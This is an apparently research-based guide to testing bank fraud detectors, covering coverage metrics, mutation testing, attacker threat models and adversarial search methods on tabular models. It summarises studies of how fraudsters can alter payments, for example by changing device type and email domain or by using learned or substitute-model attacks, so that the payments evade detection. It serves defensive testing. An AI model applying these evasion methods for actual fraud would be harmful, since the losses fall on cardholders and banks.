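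Reports of pairwise coverage also need to define the measure, because the percentage depends on what is counted. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give an example with four tests of four on-off variables in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The tests include all four combinations of values for only two of the six pairs of variables, so "simple" coverage is 33%. But they include at least two of the four combinations for every other pair, so they cover at least 16 of the 24 combinations, or 67%.

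The guide also describes 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had not designed the tests to cover combinations, but the tests covered every combination of settings for 82% of the pairs of variables. A large test suite can therefore reach good pairwise coverage by accident and still miss some combinations.

### Impossible combinations and the choice of bands

Some combinations cannot occur. If the issuer caps contactless payments at €50, for example, contactless cannot appear with any of the three higher amount bands, which leaves 86 valid pairs and 162 valid full combinations. Coverage should be measured against these totals, because otherwise tests that cover every valid combination would still score below 100%.

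The cap also makes tests 4, 7 and 10 impossible. If the tester deletes them, 15 valid pairs go untested, including "contactless" with "night", and coverage drops to 71 of 86, or 83%. The tester has to rebuild the array, and the new one needs at least 14 tests even though it has fewer pairs to cover. Three contactless tests, one for each type of customer, now have to fall in the lowest amount band. That band also needs a chip-and-PIN test and an online test, and each of the other three bands needs three tests.

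Qin and colleagues give a milder case in which one forbidden combination of three settings removes 2 of 36 configurations, and nine tests still cover every valid pair. Finding the smallest set of tests is hard in general. Serra and colleagues explain that forbidding even some pairs turns an easy problem into an NP-hard one, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. This matters little in practice because free tools produce test sets close to the minimum size, and a few extra tests cost a bank almost nothing.

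The tester should exclude a combination only if a rule of the payment system prevents it. A combination that never appears in past payments may be rare rather than impossible, and a criminal might create it deliberately.

The choice of bands has a larger effect on the result. With two amount bands instead of four (and no cap), there are 67 pairs, which nine tests could cover. With eight bands, there are 133 pairs, which need at least 24 tests. If the issuer split each of its four bands in half, the 12 tests in the table would cover at most 70% of the pairs instead of 100%. A team can therefore raise its coverage by merging bands.

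Published studies divide their factors in different ways. Slides from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop describe a study of aircraft images that divided each of 12 features into three bins of equal range. Equal ranges would suit payment amounts badly. If the largest payment in the data were €9,000, the lowest bin would run up to €3,000 and hold nearly every card payment. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) uses a clustering algorithm to set the boundaries of five bins. For a payment detector, the best boundaries are usually the amounts at which something changes, such as the contactless cap or the limit in a hand-written rule. If a bin runs from €50 to €200 and a rule starts to apply at €150, a test at €60 would mark the bin as covered without triggering the rule.

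### Combinations missing from the training data

Coverage can also compare two sets of data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced set-difference coverage for this purpose. Applied to a detector, it is the share of combinations present in operation but absent from training:

set-difference coverage = (combinations in operation but not in training) / (combinations in operation).

A value of 0 means that the training data contained every combination now in use, and 1 means that it contained none, so lower values are better despite the name.

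For example, a bank might describe each payment by three factors with two values each: customer (new or established), country (home or abroad) and channel (shop or online). Values from different factors form 12 possible pairs. The bank trained its detector on payments by established customers in all four combinations of country and channel, and by new customers in shops at home. These cover 10 of the 12 pairs. The bank then started issuing cards through an app. Last week's payments came from established customers at home, both in shops and online, and from new customers online, both at home and abroad. These cover nine pairs, two of which, "new, abroad" and "new, online", never occurred in training. Set-difference coverage, the share of last week's pairs that were missing from training, is 2 ÷ 9 = 22%.

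The result depends on the direction of comparison. Three of the ten pairs in the training data are missing from last week's payments, so the reverse figure is 3 ÷ 10 = 30%. Neither figure shows how many payments contain each pair. The two new pairs might account for a dozen payments or half of the bank's business, so the bank should also count the payments that contain an unseen pair.

A combination may be present in the training data but rare among frauds. For example, "new, online" could describe 50,000 legitimate payments and only three frauds. A NIST draft by Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) compares how often combinations occur, not just whether they occur. This approach can be applied separately to fraudulent and legitimate payments.

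### Whether coverage predicts errors

The best evidence that coverage predicts fault detection comes from ordinary software. Qin and colleagues examined 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects and found that value-combination coverage was a valid predictor of how well a set detected faults. Kuhn and colleagues explain that tests cannot reveal a fault unless they include the settings that trigger it. This reasoning applies directly to a detector's hand-written rules. A rule that declines online payments over €1,000 treats every such payment alike, so one test can show whether it works. But a learned model can treat two payments that match the same combination of values differently.

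The first evidence for learned models came from satellite images. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, describes a model that was trained to recognise aircraft in 21,151 images from one region and lost accuracy on 10,849 images from another. A model trained on the smaller set lost no accuracy on the larger one. This is surprising if more data is always better, and the summary attributes it to the combinations missing from each set. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result and rests on one pair of datasets.

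In a more controlled experiment, Cody and colleagues trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether the digit belonged to a group of digits with closed loops, the density of the ink, and the image's region in a learned map of the images.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs missing from the test images | Test pairs missing from the training images |
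|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

As accuracy fell, the test images contained fewer of the pairs seen in training. But the share of test pairs that were new to the model, which a bank would naturally watch, stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle. A bank that relied on it would have had almost no warning as accuracy collapsed. In initial tests on other data, Cody and Freeman later found that error also correlated more strongly with the share of training combinations missing from the test data than with the share of test combinations missing from the training data. A bank should therefore compute both shares.

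Unseen pairs were more useful for identifying individual images that the model was likely to misclassify. At 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training, and 18% of those with at least one new pair. A bank could similarly measure recall and false declines separately for payments with an unseen pair.

Two details limit how far this result applies to fraud detection. First, the first two factors depended on the correct answer (the digit), which a bank does not know when a payment arrives. Second, when Cody and colleagues left out the learned map, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because ink density and closed loops barely change when an image rotates. If the factors a bank chooses do not reflect a change, such as a new type of scam, coverage will not reveal it.

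Tabular data resembles payment data more closely than images do. Cody and Freeman tested three kinds of classifier on six public tables, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. For each classifier, they compared the training data separately with the records it classified correctly and those it got wrong. The coverage figures differed in almost every case, which they interpret as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors. But group size may explain the difference. The classifiers usually made fewer wrong decisions than right ones, and a smaller group of records will lack more of the training combinations regardless of the model. The difference also grew with accuracy, as it would if group size were the cause. Comparing groups of equal size would make the experiment more convincing.

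Results also varied between datasets. Cody and Freeman tried to reduce this variation with metric learning, which transforms the features so that records of different classes lie further apart. This increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, but reduced it in every comparison on a dataset of rice grains. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, used coverage to choose which records people should label. Their best coverage-based method came first in six trials, while an established method based on disagreement between models came first in seven.

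### The case against relying on coverage

Much of the criticism concerns neuron coverage, which measures how many of a neural network's internal units the tests activate. According to Cody and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2019) argued that nearly all of the possible combinations are adversarial rather than natural, and that coverage did not correlate with the number of natural inputs a network misclassified. Cody and colleagues reply that their digit results refute the second claim. Both could be right, because Li and colleagues measured the activity inside a network, while Cody and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of inputs.

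Later reviews have not settled the dispute in favour of coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and listed the correlation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. Most of that work concerns neural networks, and neuron coverage has no direct equivalent in the gradient-boosted trees that many banks use.

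*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about covering arrays. Wan and Wang used 1,500 questions to test models that answer questions about pictures. They altered each picture in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and each question in 20 ways, such as by adding typing errors. They tried all 400 combinations, so they knew which failures a smaller set of tests would miss.

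Two models from the Qwen family passed all 40 single-change tests on 540 and 658 questions, respectively. On 29% and 26% of those questions, they failed at least one test that combined changes. But they failed less than 0.6% of the individual combined tests, so an average over all the tests would have looked excellent. Wan and Wang then compared several ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question by the share of vulnerable questions each one found.

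| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models had failed | 80% | 80% |

Each array had 100% pairwise coverage of the four factors (the kind and strength of each change), yet it missed over 40% of the vulnerable questions. Wan and Wang explain that failures occurred at particular combinations of all four settings. The arrays still did better than random selection, so coverage had some value as a guide. The experiment did not involve payments, and the percentages would differ for a fraud detector. But banks also have records of where earlier detectors failed, and it makes sense to test those areas first, then use a covering array to test combinations they miss.

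In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that activating more neurons does not necessarily find more faults, and argue that tests can be judged adequate only against a system's specifications and hazards. They write about vehicles and drones, but the principle suits payments. The combination "online, new customer, night" belongs in the tests if it could let fraud through or cause an honest customer to lose a payment. The factors should come from the register, plus a few conditions that no entry mentions. The bank still needs to find out whether tests chosen this way can detect a fault.

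### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures how much the tests cover by checking whether they detect planted faults. The tester makes copies of the detector, plants one fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. *Mutation Testing framework for Machine Learning* (Raju, 2021), a technical note without experiments, gives the standard definitions. A faulty copy is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them gives a different result on it than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original.

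For the card issuer, useful mutants would include copies that

- stop updating the count of recent payments
- pass on amounts in the original currency
- replace a blank country with the customer's own
- train on data in which some known frauds carry the label "legitimate"
- raise the threshold for declining a payment from 0.9 to 0.95
- reverse the priority of two contradictory rules.

Suppose the issuer plants 20 faults and its tests catch 15. Two of the five missed faults turn out to change no decision, because each disables a rule that another rule duplicates. Excluding those two, the score is 15 ÷ 18 = 83%. The tester can use the other three to decide which tests to add. If the tests missed the currency fault, they probably contain no payment in yen, and adding one could catch the same fault if it later appears in the real detector.

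Caught mutants are harder to count when the model is learned, because many training methods involve chance, so retraining an unchanged model can alter some of its decisions. A test might therefore appear to catch a mutant when it has only detected this variation. To guard against this, the tester can retrain the original model several times and measure how much its results vary. If its recall on the tests ranges from 79% to 81%, a mutant with 80% recall has not been caught, but one with 60% recall has.

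This repetition takes a lot of computation. Raju describes mutation testing as extremely compute-intensive even for conventional programs, because every mutant has to run against the tests. A bank can test faults in rules, thresholds and feature calculations without retraining the model, so it can plant many of those and only a few in the training data.

The score depends on which faults the tester chooses. Almost any test would catch a detector that accepts everything, so crude faults can produce a high score even when the tests are weak. Faults copied from past incidents, or chosen by someone who has not seen the tests, give a fairer measure. Even then, the score is weak evidence about evasion, because a fraudster can get past a detector that has no fault in its code, data or rules.

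### Failures inside a covered combination

A detector can pass a test of a combination and still make serious errors on it. The simplest cause is too few tests. If the detector is wrong on 10% of the payments in a combination, one randomly chosen test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. It takes 29 tests to reduce that chance below 5%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) defines coverage so that a condition is under-supported when the data contains too few examples of it. A bank can likewise require a minimum number of fraudulent and genuine payments before it marks a combination as covered.

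Adding more tests does not help if their expected results are wrong. If the past payments used to test "online, night" include frauds that were labelled legitimate because nobody disputed them, the test will pass a detector that accepts those payments and fail a better one that declines them.

Some failures depend on a combination of more factors than the tests were designed to cover. A detector might wrongly accept frauds only when a new customer pays online at night. In the table of 12 tests, test 6 combines "new" with "online", tests 3 and 12 combine "online" with "night", and test 8 combines "new" with "night", but no test has all three. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 36 tests, before allowing for impossible combinations.

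*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) estimates the effect of larger combinations of changes without testing them all. If a model stays right on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs under three separate changes, and the changes act independently, it should be right on about 50% when all three occur together. Because changes often interact, Arif and colleagues train a second model on the results of tests with one or two changes to predict the results for three and four. On five image and language tasks, the error in estimated average robustness was below 7%, with 60–80% less computation. A bank can use these averages to decide which combinations to examine first, but not to identify the particular payments that get through.

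Fraudsters create a different problem because they do not choose payments at random. The combination "€200–1,000, online, established customer, home, evening" contains a vast number of possible payments. The detector may stop almost all of them, including the one in the test, and still accept an order for €212 from a shop the cardholder often uses. A fraudster who can make repeated attempts may find that order even if only one payment in ten thousand gets through. To find it first, a tester has to search within the combination as a fraudster would, varying whatever a fraudster can change.

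## Describing what a fraudster can change, know and afford

A threat model limits the search for payments that get past the detector by stating what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford. Without limits, the tester could rewrite every field until a stolen-card order became a copy of the cardholder's weekly grocery shop, which the detector should accept. If the limits are too tight, such as allowing the tester to change only the amount by a few cents, the search will find almost nothing and the detector will look safer than it is.

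### Why the threat model for images does not fit

Most research on adversarial examples concerns images. The attacker starts with a photograph that a model classifies correctly and looks for a nearly identical one that it gets wrong. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write the usual task as

maximise ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*) subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

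where *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one, *y* the correct label and ℓ the size of the model's error. The limit ε keeps the total change to the pixels so small that a person would not notice it.

This limit makes little sense for payments. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a $200 fraud sent from an Android phone, where it isn't obvious whether switching to an iPhone is a bigger change than raising the amount to $201. The fraudster also has no reason to keep changes small, since a $2,000 payment that passes is worth more than a $201 one. *FRAUD-RLA* adds that investigators look only at the few payments the software flags, so they usually miss any fraud that the software misses.

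Researchers studying image attacks also tend to assume that the attacker can freely test thousands of images on a model before using one. In payment fraud, every trial is a payment on a real card, and a failed one may get the card blocked. The fraudster therefore has to choose between trying something new, which reveals more about the detector, and repeating something that worked, which earns money. The fraudster may run out of cards before finding a method that works reliably, or the bank may retrain the detector and make what the fraudster has learned out of date.

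Finally, a thief with a card number cannot see the aggregated features that the detector computes from the card's history, whereas an image attacker can see the whole input. The detector's response can also mislead the thief. Lunghi and colleagues point out that an accepted payment may still lead to a block after an investigator reviews it. They leave open how many cards an attacker would need to be a realistic threat. The number matters because someone with unlimited cards could use each one once and ignore most of these obstacles.

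### Inputs the attacker controls, knows or cannot see

*FRAUD-RLA* divides the inputs of a payment into three groups and writes the payment as

*x* = ⟨*x*_c, *x*_k, *x*_u⟩.

The attacker chooses the controllable inputs *x*_c. When a thief orders €240 headphones with a stolen card, these include the amount, the shop and the time. The thief can see the known inputs *x*_k, such as the card's brand, but cannot change them. The unknown inputs *x*_u include the cardholder's average weekly spending and the recent fraud record of the shop's terminal.

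The same input can belong to different groups for different attackers. Average spending is unknown to a thief who bought the card number online, but known to one who has logged in to the victim's account. The tester therefore has to write a separate list for each attacker. (The controllable inputs later become the mutability mask, which freezes everything else.)

Some inputs don't fit neatly into any of these groups. For example, the thief does not know how many payments were made with the card in the last 24 hours, but each new order raises the count by one. A test should recompute such features after every simulated payment, because the number of orders may be the only suspicious thing about a long series of small ones.

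### An attacker that learns from declined payments

The attack in *FRAUD-RLA* uses reinforcement learning. In each round, the attacker

1. sees the known inputs of a payment
2. draws values for the controllable inputs from a probability distribution
3. submits the payment
4. receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if the detector declines it
5. adjusts the distribution so that values like the accepted ones become more likely.

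The distribution includes correlations between inputs, so the attacker can learn, for example, that large amounts pass only at certain kinds of shop. The attacker needs no records of past payments and no access to the model.

The experiments compared this attack with mimicry, in which the attacker studies a sample of genuine payments and imitates them without learning from the detector's responses. The detector was either a neural network or a random forest, which combines the votes of many separately trained decision trees. A rule also rejected any payment with an input among the most extreme 10% of values in the training data.

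The most realistic setting used synthetic payments and hid the histories of both the customer and the terminal. The table gives the average share of fraudulent payments accepted.

| Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Random forest | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The attacker learned quickly against the neural network, which declined about 60 of its first 300 payments and only about 10 of the next 700. It learned very little against the random forest and ended up doing about as well as mimicry.

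Before the attack, the two models had caught 81% and 82% of ordinary frauds, so a bank that compared them on past payments would have had no reason to prefer the random forest.

The random forest did worse in other settings. When only the terminal's history was beyond the attacker's control, 53% of attempts passed over 4,000 rounds. On CCFD, the real card payments with blended columns, 64% passed even when the attacker controlled a quarter of the inputs and half were hidden. But the experimenters had to assign those columns to the three groups at random, and no thief can set a blended column directly. The CCFD results show how success falls as control shrinks (it was 91% with full control), but they don't measure how often a real fraud would pass.

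More control did not always help the attacker. The attack on the neural network averaged 0.89 over 4,000 attempts when it controlled every input, compared with 0.97 when it controlled only the raw fields. This is probably because controlling every input gave it more values to learn and more chances to break the rule against extreme values.

### How far these results carry over to a bank

The datasets contained equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments. *FRAUD-RLA* notes that this balance does not directly affect the attack, but it does affect the detector. A precision of 95% and a recall of 82% on balanced data mean that the random forest flagged about 4% of legitimate payments. Few banks could decline that many, so most would have to raise the threshold, which would let more fraud through with or without an attack.

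Most of the other simplifications favour the attacker. Each attempt comes with a new set of known and unknown inputs, as if from another card, so the attacker's payments never raise a card's 24-hour count. The attacker gets an immediate and always accurate response to each attempt. The detector does not change during 4,000 attempts, and there are no investigators. Under the experiment's assumptions, a declined payment also blocks the card, so 300 attempts on the neural network would use up about 60 cards, and 4,000 attempts on the random forest would use up nearly 2,900.

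The paper acknowledges several of these gaps, including categorical fields and limits on how often a card can pay, and concludes that the attack is no immediate threat to any real system. The 97% is not a suitable figure for a bank's loss forecast. The experiment is better evidence that models with equal recall can differ greatly under attack, which is reason enough to test each candidate model this way. It did not include gradient-boosted trees, so a bank that uses them cannot assume they would do as well as the random forest.

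### What an alteration costs and what it earns

*FRAUD-RLA* counts accepted payments, whether they steal €5 or €5,000. Kireev and colleagues count money instead. They replace the distance between two records with *c*(*x*, *x*′), the cost of turning one into the other, and add up the costs of the individual changes. A cost-bounded attacker looks for any altered payment that gets the wrong decision within a fixed budget ε:

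*F*(*x*′) ≠ *y* subject to *c*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε,

where *F* is the detector's decision. A utility-bounded attacker looks at profit. If *g* is the gain from a successful fraud, the attacker goes ahead only if

*g*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ τ,

where τ is the smallest profit worth the trouble. When the alteration leaves the gain unchanged, this is the same as a budget of *g*(*x*) − τ, which grows with the payment.

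In their experiment on IEEE-CIS, the dataset of online card payments from Vesta, for example, they assume that changing the device type costs $0.10 and changing the email domain costs $0.20. Changing the card type means buying another stolen card, which costs about $20 on US darknet markets. Suppose a detector declines a fraudulent payment but would accept it after either of the changes below.

| Alteration | Cost | Profit on a $15 fraud | Profit on a $200 fraud |
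|---|---|---|---|
| New device type and email domain | $0.30 | $14.70 | $199.70 |
| New type of card | $20.00 | −$5.00 | $180.00 |

On the $15 fraud, the cheap alteration is profitable and the expensive one loses money. A test with the same fixed budget for both frauds gets one of them wrong. A $10 budget rules out using a new card on the $200 fraud, which would earn the fraudster $180. With a $30 budget, the test counts a successful attack on the $15 fraud that would lose the fraudster money.

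The experiment tested attacks on logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs), gradient-boosted trees, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. At each step, the search changed the one field that moved the score furthest per dollar. Averaged over the three models, it reversed 45% of correct decisions with a budget of $10 and 57% with $30. A new card costs more than $10, so the 45% came entirely from changing the device type and the email domain. Against TabNet with no defences, nearly every attack succeeded, and the average profit was about $125.

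A standard image attack, adapted to tables, was less successful against TabNet than the greedy search, and its changes cost more. The greedy search's solutions usually cost about as much as the cheapest possible one, but a few cost more than 100 times as much. A tester could therefore conclude that a payment is too expensive to disguise when a cheap disguise exists. With only three fields to change, the tester may be able to try every combination.

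The largest gap in this threat model is the cost of searching. The attacker can submit any record to the detector and see its exact score, free of charge, and may do so thousands of times. A thief who had to make a payment for each trial would run out of cards. A bank can combine the two approaches by charging for both alterations and failures. If *p* is the chance that the detector accepts the altered payment and *k* is the value of the card lost when it doesn't, then

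expected profit = *pg* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*k*.

If an alteration costs $0.30 and a card is worth $20, a thief needs at least 58% of $15 frauds to pass to break even, but only 9% of $200 frauds. At the random forest's acceptance rate of 28%, a $15 fraud would lose about $10 on average, while a $200 fraud would earn about $41. Large frauds can therefore remain profitable even when a detector resists an attack fairly well.

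Testers also need to estimate the attacker's gain carefully. Kireev and colleagues count the full payment as the gain, although a thief who resells a stolen phone will probably get less than its price. They also assume that the attacker cannot change the gain, whereas thieves choose how much to spend. They report that dropping this assumption made little difference to their results.

### Attackers who have seen the account

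The two main earlier studies both examine BankSealer, which ranks an Italian bank's transfers by how unusual they are for the customer. Both studies assume that the attacker can see the victim's payment history, which *FRAUD-RLA* hides from the attacker.

*Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a Trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one, has infected the victim's device. The attacker watches the victim's transfers, knows how BankSealer works and controls only the amount and timing of each fraud. The attacker tries to steal as much as possible while keeping every risk score low and staying within the customer's usual totals, defined as the mean plus one standard deviation.

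In ordinary tests with stolen login details, BankSealer ranked 90–98% of frauds in the top 1% of transfers for customers with enough history. When attackers imitated the customer and injected about 100 frauds, this fell to about 20%, or 5–8% when customers with little history were included. Staff could find all the frauds by checking the top 11% of transfers, but the bank's analysts could check only 1–5%. The paper also reports a higher detection rate, up to 80% or more, from a test with about 10,000 injected frauds in which staff checked about as many transfers as there were frauds.

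*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested a different method on six detectors. The attacker collects one month of the victim's transfers, 18 on average, and trains a substitute detector on an old set of bank data. The attacker then checks each planned fraud with the substitute and makes only the transfers it accepts. The study compared three strategies for each victim: 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000, and 5 of €15,000. The ranges below cover all three strategies when the attacker knows nothing about the real detector. An attack counts as detected if the detector flags any of the transfers from that victim.

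| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Attack transfers accepted | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 94% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 12% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

Gradient-boosted trees caught nearly as many ordinary frauds as the random forest but accepted many more of the attacker's transfers. BankSealer's result is harder to interpret because the system also missed most of the ordinary frauds. Carminati and colleagues (2020) could not tune it and kept the bank's settings, which treated mainly foreign transfers as suspicious.

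The last two columns show that the random forest accepted 63% of the €2,500 transfers but flagged at least one transfer in 93% of the attacks that used them. If the bank called the customer and froze the account after the first alert, most of these attacks would end early. A test therefore has to specify what happens after the first alert.

A few large transfers worked better than many small ones against the random forest. The attackers stole about 16% of their target amount when they used €2,500 transfers and 34% when they used €15,000 transfers. A tester who only tries splitting a theft into smaller payments could miss the more profitable strategy.

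Knowing which features the detector used, or having its training data, barely improved an attacker's results. Only an attacker with a complete copy of the detector could avoid every alert, and doing so meant abandoning many planned transfers. Keeping the list of features secret may therefore offer a bank little protection. But even the attacker who was assumed to know nothing had a month of the victim's history, so the study cannot show how much that history helps.

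*FRAUD-RLA* objects that infecting a device is much harder than stealing a card, which limits how many such attacks criminals can make. It also notes that many detectors use the history of the merchant's terminal, which malware on the customer's phone does not reveal. These are good reasons to hide the history from a stolen-card attacker, but they are weaker for bank transfers. Carminati and colleagues (2020) point out that a criminal can also use phishing to obtain the victim's password and one-time code, then read past transfers in the banking app. A scammer may also learn the balance and the last few payments just by asking the customer over the phone.

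### What real fraudsters appear to do

The available evidence suggests that most card thieves do not study their victims. *FRAUD-RLA* cites Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues (2023) for the finding that a cardholder's habits do not seem to influence most fraudsters before their first fraud with a stolen card. Lunghi's thesis, which uses industrial data, also concludes that fraudsters have limited knowledge of the cards they steal. All three works come from overlapping groups of researchers, so they do not independently confirm one another.

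*Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud Attacks* (2025) describes a typical attack as several small payments followed by a sudden jump to large amounts. This would make sense for a thief who first checks that the card works. Mimicry is the opposite approach, keeping every payment close to the customer's normal spending. Fraud records omit frauds that nobody noticed, and small payments that resemble the customer's own are the easiest to overlook, so the records cannot establish the paper's claim that attacks always include such a jump.

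Fraudsters' past behaviour also depends on the detectors they faced. In 2018, Carminati and colleagues knew of no banking Trojan that used the evasion method they tested. They expected criminals to develop one when enough banks had advanced detectors to justify the investment. A fraudster who can steal with clumsy payments has little reason to learn subtle ones, but that may change when a bank installs a detector that stops the clumsy ones. A bank should therefore test against current behaviour first, then against an attacker who adapts.

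### A threat-model template

The template below covers a thief with stolen card details and a caller who tricks a customer into making a bank transfer. The numbers of cards and attempts are examples, which a bank should replace with figures from its own cases. The bank should also record the date of any prices, because they change.

Where a cost is uncertain, the bank should use the lowest plausible value because, as Kireev and colleagues explain, a detector that withstands an attacker with low costs will also withstand one with higher costs. The bank should also repeat each test under the worst-case assumption that fraudsters can see the history. If the results barely change, it matters little whether they can.

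| | Thief with stolen card details | Caller who deceives a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Buy goods that are easy to resell | Get the customer to send money to an account the criminals control |
| Starting point | Details of 50 cards | A phone number and a convincing story |
| Can change | Shop, amount, time, number of orders, device, email address | Amount, timing, number of transfers, receiving account, what the customer tells the bank |
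| Knows but cannot change | Card brand and issuing country | The customer's balance and recent payments, if the customer reads them out |
| Cannot see | The cardholder's past spending, the shop's fraud record, the score | The score, the bank's information about the receiving account |
| Feedback | Accepted or declined at once; a block may follow later | Whatever the customer reports, including warnings on the screen |
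| Cost of changes | $0.10 for a device type, $0.20 for an email domain, $20 for another card | The caller's time; a new receiving account |
| Cost of failure | The card | The customer's trust, and perhaps the receiving account |
| Budget | 50 cards and 300 attempts in two weeks | Three attempts during one call |
| Stops when | The next attempt has a negative expected profit, or the cards run out | The customer becomes suspicious, or the account is empty |
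| Least certain assumption | The thief has not logged in to the victim's account | The customer follows the caller's instructions despite a warning |
| Test | Alter confirmed card frauds in the permitted fields, updating each card's history after every order | Change the size, number and timing of confirmed scam transfers, keeping the customer's real device and login |
| Result to report | Money stolen and cards blocked after 50, 100 and 300 attempts | Money sent before the first decline, referral or warning |

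## Generating adversarial transactions that obey the rules of the data

A threat model lists what a fraudster can change about a payment. The tester then has to find changes that would get a fraud past the detector, and there are usually too many possibilities to try by hand. Search algorithms can do this, but most come from research on images. On payments, they tend to produce records that could not exist, such as a card that is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard. Payment software would normally reject such a record before the detector scored it. A useful test therefore needs a search that suits the model and altered payments that are feasible, meaning that they satisfy all the validity rules of the data.

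### How the searches work

Attack algorithms differ in what they require the attacker to see: the inside of the model, its score, or only its decision.

A gradient-based search uses the inside of the model. The gradient measures how much the model's error would grow if each input increased slightly, so it shows which way to move every input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in that direction:

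*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ℓ),

where *x* is the original record, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error and ε is the size of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the record back inside a permitted range after each one.

A score-based search uses only the model's score. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that move the score in the attacker's favour. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) makes a small change to one input feature at a time and uses the resulting change in the score to estimate the gradient.

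A decision-based search such as HopSkipJump uses only the detector's decision to accept or decline each payment. It starts from an accepted record and moves it towards the fraudulent one, stopping before the detector would decline it. The result is an accepted record that resembles the fraud as closely as possible. A thief at an online checkout has about the same information, but could not make as many attempts as the search needs.

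Gradient-based searches do not work on tree models, because a tree's score changes in jumps. A tree might split transactions by whether the amount exceeds €500. Lowering the amount from €540 to €539 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. ZOO has the same problem, since its small changes to the input usually don't change the score. Square Attack and HopSkipJump can make changes large enough to cross the €500 threshold.

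Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) compared these searches on four security datasets in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. The table shows the average accuracy of XGBoost, a common form of gradient-boosted trees, as the limit on each change rose from zero to 0.3 standard deviations.

| Data | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
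| Network intrusions | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Traffic from connected devices | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Encrypted traffic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

A tester who used only ZOO would have concluded that XGBoost was almost immune on three of the four datasets. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps on the phishing data made no difference. The table can help testers choose a search, but it cannot show how many realistic attacks would succeed, because none of the searches enforced validity rules.

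Tree models can also be hard to fool. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used an exact search, which proves whether any record within a permitted range would escape detection. On network-traffic data, a random forest was guaranteed to detect at least 98.8% of attacks within the wider of two ranges, and XGBoost at least 99.3%. An ordinary search can miss a record that would escape detection, so a bank should run an exact search where its model is small enough.

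### Attacking through a substitute

An attacker who cannot see the detector can work on a substitute model, as in the bank-transfer attacks that Carminati and colleagues tested. The attack transfers if payments that evade the substitute also evade the real detector, which can happen because models trained on similar payments often learn similar patterns. Transfer also makes gradient-based searches useful against tree models, since the attacker can run the search on a neural network and submit the resulting payments to a tree model.

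*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), an early study, adapted three image attacks to XGBoost. The standard software had a 0% success rate on loan applications because it stopped searching as soon as the score fell below 0.5, while the model flagged anything above 0.192. With the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, even after the researchers corrected illegal values and froze fields that an applicant could not edit.

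ZOO was one of the three, although it later failed against XGBoost in the security experiments. The loan experiment set no fixed limit on the size of a change, which probably let ZOO cross the trees' split thresholds.

Cartella and colleagues also used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a production system. The system gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals and automatically accepted six (13.6% of the 44). The sample is small and the details are confidential, but few published results come from a live system.

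*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher transfer rate on CCFD, the dataset of real card payments with blended columns. An FGSM attack on a logistic regression model reduced its recall from 0.92 to 0.56. A random forest then accepted 34 (94%) of the 36 altered frauds that had fooled the first model.

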